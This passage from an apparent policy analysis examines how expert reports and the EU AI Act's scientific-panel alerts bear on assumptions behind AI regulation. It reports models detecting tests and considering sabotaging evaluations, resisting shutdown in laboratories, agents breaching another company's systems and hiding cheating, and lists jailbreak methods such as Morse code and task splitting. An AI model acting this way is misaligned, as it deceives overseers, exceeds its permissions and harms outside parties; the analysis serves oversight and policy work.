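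The Index also tracks AI legislation. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) reports that American states passed a record number of AI-related bills while federal policy moved towards deregulation. Japan, South Korea and Italy each passed a national AI law in 2025. These counts don't test the assumptions behind the laws, but they indicate how many legislatures may need to know if an assumption is false.

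Public opinion affects what legislatures do about AI. The AI Index reports that 73 per cent of experts expect AI to have a good effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23 per cent of the public. Among the countries surveyed, Americans had the least trust in their own government to regulate AI, at 31 per cent. People worldwide trusted the EU more than the United States or China to regulate it well.

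## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

Epoch AI, METR and Stanford HAI mostly publish numbers and leave readers to work out what they mean for a law. Two international groups of scientists also publish judgements, including on whether officials can rely on tests before a model's release and on safeguards after it. One writes the International AI Safety Report, and the other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly created in 2025. The two groups matter most for assumptions about testing and safeguards, on which the trackers have little evidence.

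### Who writes the Safety Report

At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments asked for a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and its risks. The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and its AI Security Institute hosts the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). An interim report was published in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and has final responsibility for it.

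According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a team of more than 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil-society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel, and the writers incorporate comments "where appropriate". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed the second edition. The report assesses these companies' safeguards, and they could comment on the draft but not change it.

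The European Union, the OECD, the United Nations and 29 countries, including China, each nominated a member of the Expert Advisory Panel. The United States, whose companies make most of the leading models, did not nominate anyone, although many American researchers worked on the report. Panel members give only technical feedback and cannot block a finding.

The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. Each section on a risk ends with the choices facing policymakers and the drawbacks of each. In the section on loss of control, for example, one choice is whether to keep AI out of critical infrastructure, which may sacrifice benefits, or allow it in, which may increase risk if safeguards prove inadequate. An official therefore can't cite the report as advice to change a threshold, but can cite findings that would justify the change.

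### How the writers express uncertainty

The report defines *loss of control* as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It gives no probability for this. According to the report, some experts find such scenarios implausible and others find them likely enough to deserve attention, because they have different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

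The International AI Safety Report treats the effect of AI on jobs the same way. Economists disagree about the size of the effect partly because they disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. This shows a regulator which facts would settle the argument, much as a signpost does in RAND's planning method.

When the International AI Safety Report attributes a view to "some experts", it might mean three people in a hundred or sixty, and a regulator who wants to update a probability needs to know which. The phrase "could not rule out" is also easy to misread. The report says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A company with a harmless model and poor tests would say the same thing as a company with a dangerous model, so the statement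 is mainly evidence about the tests.

### Why Key Updates began and what they changed

The writers decided within a year that an annual report could not keep up with the field, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They started to issue *Key Updates*, short reports on the subjects that have changed most since the last full edition.

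The first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025), published on 15 October 2025, covered capabilities. It quantified the recent improvement and attributed most of it to new training techniques applied after pre-training and to models that compute for longer before they answer. Earlier gains had come mainly from larger models.

| Measure | Earlier result | Result in the first Key Update |
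|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in many subjects | Under 5% for models from early 2024 | About 26% in August 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming problems | About 40% in late 2024 | Over 60% |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 18 minutes a year before | Over 2 hours |

The writers warned against taking these scores at face value. One analysis found that models' answers overlapped word for word with SWE-bench Verified problems by up to 35 per cent, against 18 per cent for similar tasks from other coding tests, which suggests that the models had memorised some of the answers. On a newer coding test built to prevent this, the best model solved 53 per cent of the medium problems and none of the hard ones without outside tools. The summary alone would have given a minister a more optimistic picture of AI's coding ability than the whole update.

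The second Key Update, published on 25 November 2025, covered safeguards. The full edition, published ten weeks later, reported that attacks on safeguards were succeeding less often than before but still at a high rate, and that developers were increasingly combining several layers of protection. In 2025, twelve companies had published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models. A few jurisdictions had begun to make such voluntary practices legally required.

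The February 2026 edition also narrowed the report's scope to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition had covered.

The second edition uses evidence published before December 2025, a cut-off two months before its release. It correctly says that the time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is close to METR's own figure for that period. But the cut-off excluded METR's re-estimate, published five days before the report, which showed much faster growth since 2023. Readers relying on the report would therefore underestimate the current pace.

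No third Key Update appears to have come out by early December 2026, and there is no public date for the next full edition. The first two editions appeared shortly before international AI summits, in January and February, so early 2027 is a reasonable guess for the next. At the Indian summit, Bengio pledged continued support for independent assessments, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The long gap is hard to reconcile with Bengio's reason for starting the updates, that important changes can happen within months.

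### What tests before release can miss

In its October 2025 update, the Safety Report team said that a few studies, mostly in laboratories, had caught models recognising that they were in a test and misleading the testers. In February 2026 the team wrote that models were more often telling tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in the tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release, which directly challenges the testing premise.

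One study behind the finding, by Schoen and colleagues (2025), examined OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, which writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In one test the model answered questions about dangerous capabilities after learning that a high score might lead to those capabilities being removed. It wrote in its chain of thought that it might be in a test, and considered whether to sabotage its answers so that it would be deployed. In another test the researchers gave the model unrealistic tasks to see whether it would falsely mark them as complete. It wrote that the tasks made no sense and that this might be a test.

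These two extracts show that a model can recognise a test, but not how often this happens or how often it changes the result. Other experiments come closer to answering the second question. When researchers told models that a high score would restrict their deployment, some scored lower than usual.

Suppose an official is 80 per cent confident that a new model is not dangerous, and that a good test would catch a dangerous model nine times in ten. If the test finds nothing, the official's confidence should rise to 98 per cent. But if dangerous models detect the test and underperform on it half the time, the test catches only 45 per cent of them, and the same result should raise confidence to only 88 per cent. The remaining risk is about five times higher, but the official could not tell this from the test result.

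Developers can train models not to evade tests, but Bengio and colleagues report that early attempts have reduced the behaviour without eliminating it. Penalising evasion can also train a model to hide its plans better from the people monitoring it.

The problem may be growing. The *AI safety* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI carried a one-line summary of a report by The Decoder that OpenAI's newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. A one-line summary is weak evidence, but a company has little reason to cast doubt on its own safety tests unless it has seen the problem.

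Tests can also fail when the model isn't hiding anything. The Safety Report calls the difference between a model's test results and its behaviour in real use the *evaluation gap*. In one study it cites, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, agreeing with users' false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice. But they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models.

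If a model made such errors in 10 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning, it would make them in 20 to 40 per cent afterwards. The finding matters for California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish new assessments only for new or substantially modified models. A company might reasonably consider a friendlier tone a minor change. But the study measured ordinary errors and performance on general benchmarks, so it provides only indirect evidence about tests for catastrophic abilities.

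A second study cited in the report found the same pattern outside the laboratory. Across more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong benchmark scores still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. The Safety Report does not give the number of these answers, so readers cannot tell from it how large the gap is between benchmark scores and performance in real use.

Models tend to be less useful at real work than their benchmark scores suggest, so an official relying on those scores would overestimate their capability. When safety tests miss a harmful tendency, the results understate how dangerous the model is. A regulator cannot correct for both errors by adjusting every score in the same direction.

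The evidence in the Safety Report is therefore good reason to doubt that a clean test result means a model is safe, since a model can hide its abilities. It is weaker evidence that tests are useless, because a model can't easily fake skills it lacks, so a test that finds a dangerous ability is still informative. Officials can rely on a result that shows a dangerous ability much more than on a clean one, but the laws treat both as results of an assessment the developer has completed.

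### How often attackers defeat safeguards

The safeguard premise holds only if protections that a developer judged adequate at release keep working. The Safety Report's main evidence is a chart of *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file so that an AI agent follows the attacker instead of its user. The chart shows how often attackers succeeded within ten attempts against major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. Bengio and colleagues describe this rate as falling over time but still relatively high.

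The Safety Report took the chart from Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which drew on a study by Zou and colleagues (2025). The study collected more than 60,000 attacks from the public that made leading models break their companies' own rules. Having many outsiders attack many models is a better test than having a company's staff attack their own product. But the figures warrant some caution because they reached the Safety Report through a developer comparing itself with its competitors.

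The ten-attempt rule greatly affects the results. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would depend as follows on the share of single attempts that the safeguard stops.

| Single attempts stopped | Chance that one of 10 succeeds | Chance that one of 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | Over 99% |
| 95% | 40% | 99% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% |

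A company could truthfully say that its safeguard stops 95 per cent of attacks even though a patient attacker would still get through. Real attempts are not fully independent, so repeating one failed attack works less well than the table suggests, but attackers can switch methods. The methods in the Safety Report include writing the request in Morse code, translating it into a language that is rare in the model's training data, and splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking questions asked in separate conversations. Each question can pass a filter that checks one request at a time.

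The chart shows how strong each model's protections were shortly after release, when the developers measured them, so it does not test the safeguard premise, which is about what happens to those protections later. For closed models, which people can use only through the developer, the Safety Report describes attackers continually finding new methods and developers updating their models in response. A model could therefore be better or worse protected a year after release, depending on who is ahead, and a regulator cannot tell which from an assessment made at release.

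Bengio thinks attackers are ahead in at least one field, cybersecurity. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview about the February edition, he said models' ability to help hackers had grown far faster than developers' ability to detect and block such use. His example was a series of cyberattacks in late 2025 in which hackers, allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Laboratory attacks cannot provide this kind of evidence of real misuse of a released product, but a single case is weak evidence of how common such failures are.

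For *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, the safeguard premise is much weaker. Users can remove the protections by training the model further, and the developer cannot recall the copies or force anyone to install an update. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If the same is true of dangerous abilities, a closed model's safeguards can keep an ability from attackers for a year at most, however well they work. The gap may be longer for dangerous abilities, because developers can filter dangerous material out of an open-weight model's training data. The Safety Report describes this method as promising, but more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

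The Safety Report has less to add on the other three premises. It agrees that inference-time compute may make training-compute thresholds less effective. It also says that leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. This weakens the market-entry premise but doesn't show that any such system has caused harm. On the pace of lawmaking, the report says that AI changes month by month while major laws take years, although small amendments such as the Omnibus ban on AI-generated sexual images can be much quicker.

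### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in resolution A/RES/79/325 on 26 August 2025. It has 40 members from 37 countries, and its co-chairs are Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, from the UN Innovation Network, describes the panel's mandate as strictly scientific and non-political.

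The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, ten months after the resolution, and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027, according to its press release (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). It sent the preliminary report to all 193 UN member states just before a meeting on AI governance in Geneva. Summarising the report's conclusions in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa said that the pace of AI is not slowing, power is concentrating and control is not guaranteed.

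The panel estimated that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. This range covers both the long-run rate in the Safety Report and the faster recent one, so it describes the pace better than a single figure would. The panel also said that safety tools often depend on the limited test data that companies choose to disclose, which fits the mostly blank table of safety results in the Stanford AI Index.

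Some of the panel's statements are weaker evidence than they sound. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* quotes the panel as saying there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. Most complicated machines lack such guarantees too. The statement would be true whether AI safeguards usually work or usually fail, so an official who already trusts them could accept it without changing their mind.

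The panel found that AI systems have violated safety instructions in laboratories to avoid being shut down. This is some evidence that developers can't reliably train models to obey, though the laboratory conditions may have made disobedience more likely than it would be in ordinary use.

On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the risk of losing human control over AI. According to the panel's web page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the brief draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR and wider research. Its main case is an incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during training and evaluation. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power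 and cybersecurity that governments could consider, but makes no recommendations.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), challenges the safeguard premise much more directly than anything in the Safety Report. The panel says that safeguards are not advancing as fast as capabilities and that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It also says it remains uncertain whether safeguards designed today will work once agents can understand them and plan around them.

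The panel's evidence supports the challenge less clearly than its wording suggests. The panel says the immediate lesson of the breach is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. If that is the whole explanation, the protections were never adequate, and the case does not show whether adequate protections stop working over time. The panel's deeper concern is that training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. If this is right, better security would reduce the risk only until agents learned to get around it. Both explanations may be partly true, and one case can't show how much each contributed.

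The case is stronger evidence against the market-entry premise. OpenAI was still training and evaluating the agents when they compromised another company's systems, so no duty that depends on placing a model on the market could yet apply to what they did.

The two bodies differ in several ways that affect how a regulator should use them.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
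|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | General Assembly resolution of August 2025 |
| Scope | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI generally |
| First publication | Interim report in May 2024, 6 months after the mandate | Preliminary report in July 2026, 10 months after the mandate |
| First full report | January 2025, 14 months after the mandate | Planned for 2027 |
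| Between full reports | Two Key Updates, in October and November 2025 | A thematic brief in September 2026 |
| Rule on agreement | Writers have full discretion and report disagreements | Broad scientific consensus before including a finding |
| Recommendations | None | None in the brief |

The UN panel published its brief less than three months after the events it analysed, but describes it as an "advance unedited version" that it will revise. An official who cites the brief should note the version's date, because a later version may be more cautious.

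The two bodies also define loss of control differently. For the UN panel, it means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Safety Report uses a stricter definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. In February the Safety Report said that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. In September the UN panel said that stopping one incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control agents today. Both statements can be true, and part of the apparent change in scientific opinion comes from the difference in definitions.

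### Does consensus soften or delay findings?

Scientists who must agree on a text tend to leave out whatever some of them reject, and critics of expert panels often object that the resulting reports are too mild or too late. This objection applies most directly to the UN panel, which Ressa told reporters had deliberately required broad scientific consensus before including a finding.

Requiring unanimity could delay a panel's conclusions. Suppose a panel will state that a regulatory premise is probably false only when every member thinks so, and that each new independent finding is five times as likely if the premise is false as if it is true. A member who starts out 80 per cent confident in the premise needs one such finding to fall below 50 per cent. A member who starts at 95 per cent needs two, and one who starts at 99 per cent needs three. The panel has to wait for its most confident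 member, so if findings arrive every six months, a panel of these three would publish its conclusion a year after the first member reached it.

Real panels require only "broad" consensus, which is a looser standard than unanimity. But the calculation also shows why a consensus statement is valuable. A finding that sceptics have come to accept is stronger evidence than one accepted only by people who already expected it. When a panel that requires consensus says a premise is failing, officials should take this seriously, but the panel's silence is weak evidence that the premise holds.

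The Safety Report has a better defence, because its writers do not need agreement. Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, but have no such power over the Safety Report. Its writers can print a minority view next to a majority one, as they did on loss of control. The disclaimer that the report may not represent the views of its chair, any contributor or any government gives them more freedom.

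The Safety Report looks dated on some points, more because of its evidence cut-off than because its writers wanted agreement. In February the report said that current agents could not sustain the long autonomous operation that loss of control would require, and that only laboratory experiments had shown AI systems persisting despite attempts to shut them down. Within months, OpenAI's agents had bypassed network restrictions and tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator. These incidents did not meet the report's definition of loss of control, but a regulator who still relied on its February wording that summer would have been too relaxed. More frequent Key Updates would help more than changing how the writers reach agreement.

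The UN panel's brief is some evidence that consensus does not have to produce soft language. The press release is plainer than most scientific reports, even though the panel's 40 members come from many countries with different interests. However, the panel was writing about a breach that both companies had already disclosed and METR had investigated, and it is easier to agree that safeguards have failed after a public failure. Agreeing on a warning before an incident would be harder, and the brief does not show whether the panel could do it.

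### Do the reports lean towards catastrophic risks?

Critics also say these reports pay too much attention to catastrophe and too little to harms that are already happening. The Safety Report's narrower scope supports this criticism, since the 2026 edition contains little about biased decisions or the environmental harms of AI. Bengio, who has publicly warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, leads both bodies. The UN panel also chose loss of control as the subject of its first brief.

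The Safety Report responds that its scope was narrowed to complement work on broader harms, including the UN panel's. The 2026 edition still covers scams, intimate deepfakes, unreliable products, jobs and people's dependence on chatbots. Its contributors include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who are well known for doubting predictions that AI will soon transform everything. The UN panel's preliminary report covered inequality, child sexual abuse material and deaths linked to chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs. On balance, the criticism applies somewhat to the Safety Report's choice of subjects but little to how it describes them, because its section on loss of control presents sceptics' views fairly.

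The Safety Report's narrow scope matters less for the five premises than it would for the AI Act as a whole. The compute threshold, tests and safeguards in these laws are mostly there to prevent large-scale harm, so regulators need evidence about severe risks to judge them. The AI Act's lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices concern employment, policing and other everyday uses, so the report is a weaker source on whether those lists are still right.

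*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a different criticism of the first edition, from the standpoint of system safety, the branch of engineering in which Nancy Leveson works. It objects that the report concentrated on technical ways to reduce risk, and that reliability and safety are related but different. A model can do exactly what its makers intended and still cause harm because of how an organisation uses it. The second edition partly answers this by discussing companies' incentives, the information they withhold, the weakness of public institutions, and ways for society to recover from AI failures.

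If safety depends on the whole system around a model, a test of the model alone can miss the danger even when the model does not hide its abilities. The UN panel says that the problem for governments is shifting from AI models to AI agents, and one of its members, Qinghua Lu, called for assurance that covers both the AI and the system around it. Article 55 of the AI Act still requires evaluations of models, so a provider could carry them out properly and learn little about what its customers' agents will do with passwords, payment systems and internet access.

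## The EU scientific panel's power to issue a qualified alert

The EU's scientific panel comes closer than any source described so far to obliging an official to respond. If most of its members suspect a particular model is dangerous, they can send the AI Office a qualified alert, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act on it. Article 90 of the AI Act creates this power, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) adds the detailed rules.

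The Commission selects the panel's experts for renewable two-year terms. They must be independent of every AI provider and may "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 68*). The Commission filled all 60 places in June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

### From a suspicion to a vote

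Under *Article 90* (European Commission), the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model (a) poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or (b) meets the conditions of Article 51 for classification as a model with systemic risk.

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard. A scientist who saw a one-in-five chance that a model could help someone attack a power grid would have reason to suspect a risk, even if she thought the model was probably harmless. Officials should therefore read an alert as a request to investigate, not as the panel's conclusion that a model is dangerous.

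Point (b) is partly circular. A model meets Article 51 if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission has decided that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The panel has no reason to alert the Commission to its own decision, so in practice an alert under point (b) has to concern the model's capabilities. It can still cover models trained on less than 10^25 FLOP, because tests could show that a smaller model has high-impact capabilities.

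Panel members can start preparing an alert at any time without the Commission's permission. They must include the provider's point of contact, the relevant facts and their reasons, and they may add information they have gathered themselves. A simple majority of the panel's members, 31 of 60, must then approve the alert.

The rule counts all members, so anyone who does not vote makes an alert harder to pass. If 45 of the 60 members voted, 30 for and 15 against, the alert would fail. The panel's rules of procedure could change this, because they must cover voting by silence, in which members who raise no objection normally count as agreeing. If the rules allowed that for alerts, the 15 members who did not vote would count in favour, and the alert would pass by 45 to 15.

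The panel can adopt rules for sending alerts only on a proposal from its secretariat and with the secretariat's agreement. The AI Office runs the secretariat together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The AI Office, which receives the alerts, therefore has a say in how hard they are to send.

### Two weeks to decide

Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to either launch a measure under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act or close the alert. It may first ask for more information, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the panel supplies it. On a literal reading, the two weeks start again when the panel does so.

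| Date | What happens | Deadline for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The Office receives the alert | 15 March |
| 12 March | The Office asks for more information | None |
| 2 April | The panel supplies it | 16 April |

In this example the Office could hold the alert for 46 days without missing a deadline, and the regulation doesn't limit how many times it may ask for more information. The rule has a fair reason behind it, since a badly supported alert could harm a company that has done nothing wrong. But the provider may have the information the Office wants, and the panel can get it from the provider only through the Office.

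The deadline applies only to the first decision. The Commission could meet it by sending the provider a letter asking for documents, and the regulation sets no date by which the Commission must finish an investigation or designate a model.

The Office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it launches a measure, but the regulation does not require it to tell the Board when it closes an alert or to give the panel its reasons. By contrast, when the Office refuses the panel's request for a provider's documents, it must state its reasons, and it must report regularly to the Board on all such requests.

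### What can follow an alert

*Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* describe the European Commission's three powers to investigate and correct a provider. The Commission can also designate the model as one with systemic risk under *Article 52*.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information, Article 91 | Demand documents and answers by a set date | The information is necessary to assess compliance, or for the panel's tasks |
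| Evaluation, Article 92 | Test the model, with access to its source code if needed | Documents are not enough to assess compliance, or the model is one with systemic risk |
| Measures, Article 93 | Demand compliance or mitigation; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Mitigation needs an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Designation, Article 52 | Place the model under the duties of Article 55 | The criteria in Annex XIII |

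Providers have reason to take these steps seriously. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

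The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission, when it evaluates a model, ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own staff, including the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission may also make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. This would make it harder for the provider to learn the questions and train later models on them, although a model could still detect that it was being tested.

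The Commission may appoint panel members as evaluators without an open call. Members who raised a suspicion may understand it best, but they would also be testing their own claim. The rules require a check for ties between an evaluator and a provider but do not address this problem. The Commission could reduce it by adding evaluators who had no part in the alert.

The Commission's evaluation power may have a gap where an alert would be most useful. The Commission can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk only if it is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The provider of a dangerous model below the threshold could argue that its model lacks this status until the Commission designates it, so the tests that would justify designation must wait. The wording supports that argument, but it also supports the reply that a model with high-impact capabilities already has the status,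 even if it is unlisted.

### Which ground leads to designation

Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert under point (a) of Article 90(1), which covers concrete risks. It does not mention point (b), the ground that concerns classification. This omission looks stranger in light of Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, which presents alerts as a way for the panel to tell the AI Office about models the Office should possibly classify.

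This could be a drafting error. Article 91(3) probably contains one, because it cites Article 68(2) for the panel's tasks, which are in Article 68(3). But Article 92 also singles out alerts under point (a), and two matching references are less likely to be accidental.

The text makes sense on another reading, in which an alert under point (b) leads to Article 52(1) and an alert under point (a) leads to Article 52(4) and the criteria in Annex XIII. Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the Commission when its model has high-impact capabilities. It also lets the Commission designate a model with systemic risks that nobody has notified, which is the situation Recital 113 describes.

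The practical difference is small, because the Commission can always designate a model on its own initiative after reading an alert. If panel members have evidence for both grounds, they would still be wise to cite both, since that would give a provider less to dispute in court.

The criteria in Annex XIII are poorly suited to some dangerous models. Prighter's *Annex XIII* first lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. It then lists the kinds of input and output a model handles, its benchmark results and autonomy, and its number of business and other users.

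The first three criteria overlap heavily because parameters and training data largely determine training compute. If an official simply counted criteria, a compact but dangerous model's small size would therefore almost always count against designation three times. The Commission has to "take into account" the criteria, but it can give most weight to what the model can do. It can also amend Annex XIII by delegated act.

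Designation lasts at least six months in practice, because a provider cannot ask for a reassessment sooner. The request must give new reasons. The Commission must keep a public list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

### Documents, pay and publicity

The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The member leading the task, called the *rapporteur*, makes the request with the backing of at least a third of the members (20 of 60). The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than the task needs. The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete request and may refuse it as unnecessary or disproportionate.

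Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative first need officials to appoint one of them as rapporteur. Under Article 7 of the European Commission's 2025 regulation, the Commission appoints the rapporteur in consultation with the panel's chair, while Article 15 refers to a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat.

If the provider hands over the documents, only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, may read them. Approving an alert takes 31 votes, so at least 28 would normally have to come from members who had not seen the evidence. Those members would rely on three colleagues' account of it, much as readers of METR's work at Anthropic rely on METR.

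These limits affect the panel's coverage. Members can test open-weight models themselves and probe closed models that the public can use. They know far less about models that a company keeps to itself, so they would need the documents most for those.

The payment rules also favour the AI Office's agenda. Rapporteurs and contributors receive pay only for tasks that the Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative work unpaid. Most of them work in academia, and a well-supported alert could take weeks of testing and writing. Paying for each alert would reward members for raising alarms, but an allowance for preparatory work, whether or not an alert followed, would avoid that problem.

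Article 12 of the regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations on its tasks under Article 68(3), unless they involve confidential business information, trade secrets or the Union's strategic interests. The article does not list alerts for publication, so the public might never hear of one.

The best argument for publishing alerts is that Article 68(3) lists alerting among the panel's tasks, so an alert is arguably an opinion given in carrying out that task. However, the regulation covers alerts in a separate chapter and has members send them through a secure interface. An alert would also usually contain details that a provider would call confidential. The secretariat could publish a short notice of the alert and the Office's decision, without the evidence, but the regulation does not clearly require even that.

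Until it does so, the lack of a published alert is weak evidence about the premises, because the panel may have sent one that the Office closed.

### How much force an alert has

People who follow the panel disagree about how powerful it is. Those who consider it strong can point out that it is free from instructions and may raise an alert without being asked. They can also cite Recital 163, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90*, according to which alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations".

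Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on alerts to monitor models during the year before it gained full investigative powers in August 2026. It did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, when two months of that year were left.

Article 90(2) supports the weaker reading, because the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert but has no duty to. A recital can help interpret a law but cannot turn "may" into "must". The Commission's page *AI Scientific Panel* calls the panel an "expert advisory body". The Commission can also investigate and designate models without an alert, so an alert adds hardly anything to its legal powers.

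The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the rules on general-purpose models as "exclusively supervised and enforced by the Commission". So if the AI Office closes an alert, the panel cannot take the same evidence to a national regulator with power over those rules.

The weaker reading of the law is right, so the Commission may act on an alert but does not have to. An alert's practical force depends mostly on how embarrassing it would be for the Commission to ignore it. If 31 independent scientists had publicly warned about a model that later caused serious harm, the officials who closed their alert would have much more to explain than if it had stayed confidential. Uncertainty about whether alerts will be published therefore weakens the panel more than the word "may" does.

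In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, called the panel one of Europe's most influential digital governance bodies, but argued that it needed people with direct experience of testing advanced models from outside the companies. He criticised the rule that each member state should normally have at least one expert on the panel. If only ten members could judge the evidence on a biological risk, they would have to persuade 21 others to trust them to win the vote on an alert.

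### A dangerous model below the threshold

Article 90 lets the panel issue alerts about individual models but gives it no ground for reporting that a rule has stopped working, so the panel can present evidence against a rule's premise only as evidence about a particular model. Such evidence can be enough to challenge the compute premise.

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model that Epoch AI estimates took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, with an upper bound of 6 × 10^24. Four panel members download it and find that it can plan and carry out a complicated cyberattack with little human help. They don't need documents from the provider because they can run the model. They draft an alert that cites both grounds, and 35 members approve it.

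The AI Office would probably begin by requesting information about the model's training, and the answer could change what the alert means for the law. If the developer had distilled the model from a larger one and used 9 × 10^24 FLOP to generate the synthetic data, the total under Recital 111 would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The model would then be above the threshold, and the provider would be at fault for not notifying the Commission.

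If the Commission designated the model even though its official compute total stayed below 10^25, the case would be direct evidence against the compute premise. It would be better evidence than most of what the public trackers offer, because the Commission would have a compute figure from the developer and could have tested the model for danger instead of general ability.

A qualified alert should move a regulator more if it leads to a designation that confirms the panel's suspicion. The alert alone might be twice as likely if the premise is false as if it is true. The alert and the confirming designation together might be five times as likely, which would lower a regulator's confidence in the premise from 80 per cent to 44 per cent. The factor should not be much higher, because lawmakers included the designation procedure in case of exceptions, and they expected some. A second confirmed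 case from a different developer would damage the premise far more, since it would suggest that exceptions were becoming routine.

Articles 90 to 93 do not require the Commission to draw that conclusion. It could designate the model, impose the duties of Article 55 and leave the threshold as it is, although Article 51(3) allows the Commission to change it. The public list might not help outsiders either, because Article 52(6) does not require the Commission to give a model's training compute or to say whether the model was listed because of its compute or because of a designation.

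Alerts can also reveal only one kind of error in the threshold. The panel can use them to report a dangerous model below the threshold, but not harmless models above it. Providers of harmless models can contest the presumption themselves, and they have good reason to.

If a released model's protections had failed and users were obtaining dangerous help from it, the panel could send an alert under point (a), and the case would count against the safeguard premise. The market-entry premise is harder to challenge with an alert, because lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models still in testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had broken into outside organisations, while lawyers argued that the Act's research exemption excluded testing.

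Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's statement that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but considers that the Act applies if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. On that view, the Commission could not yet act on an alert about a dangerous model still inside a laboratory. It could act after an escape, but the harm that an early warning was meant to prevent might already have happened.

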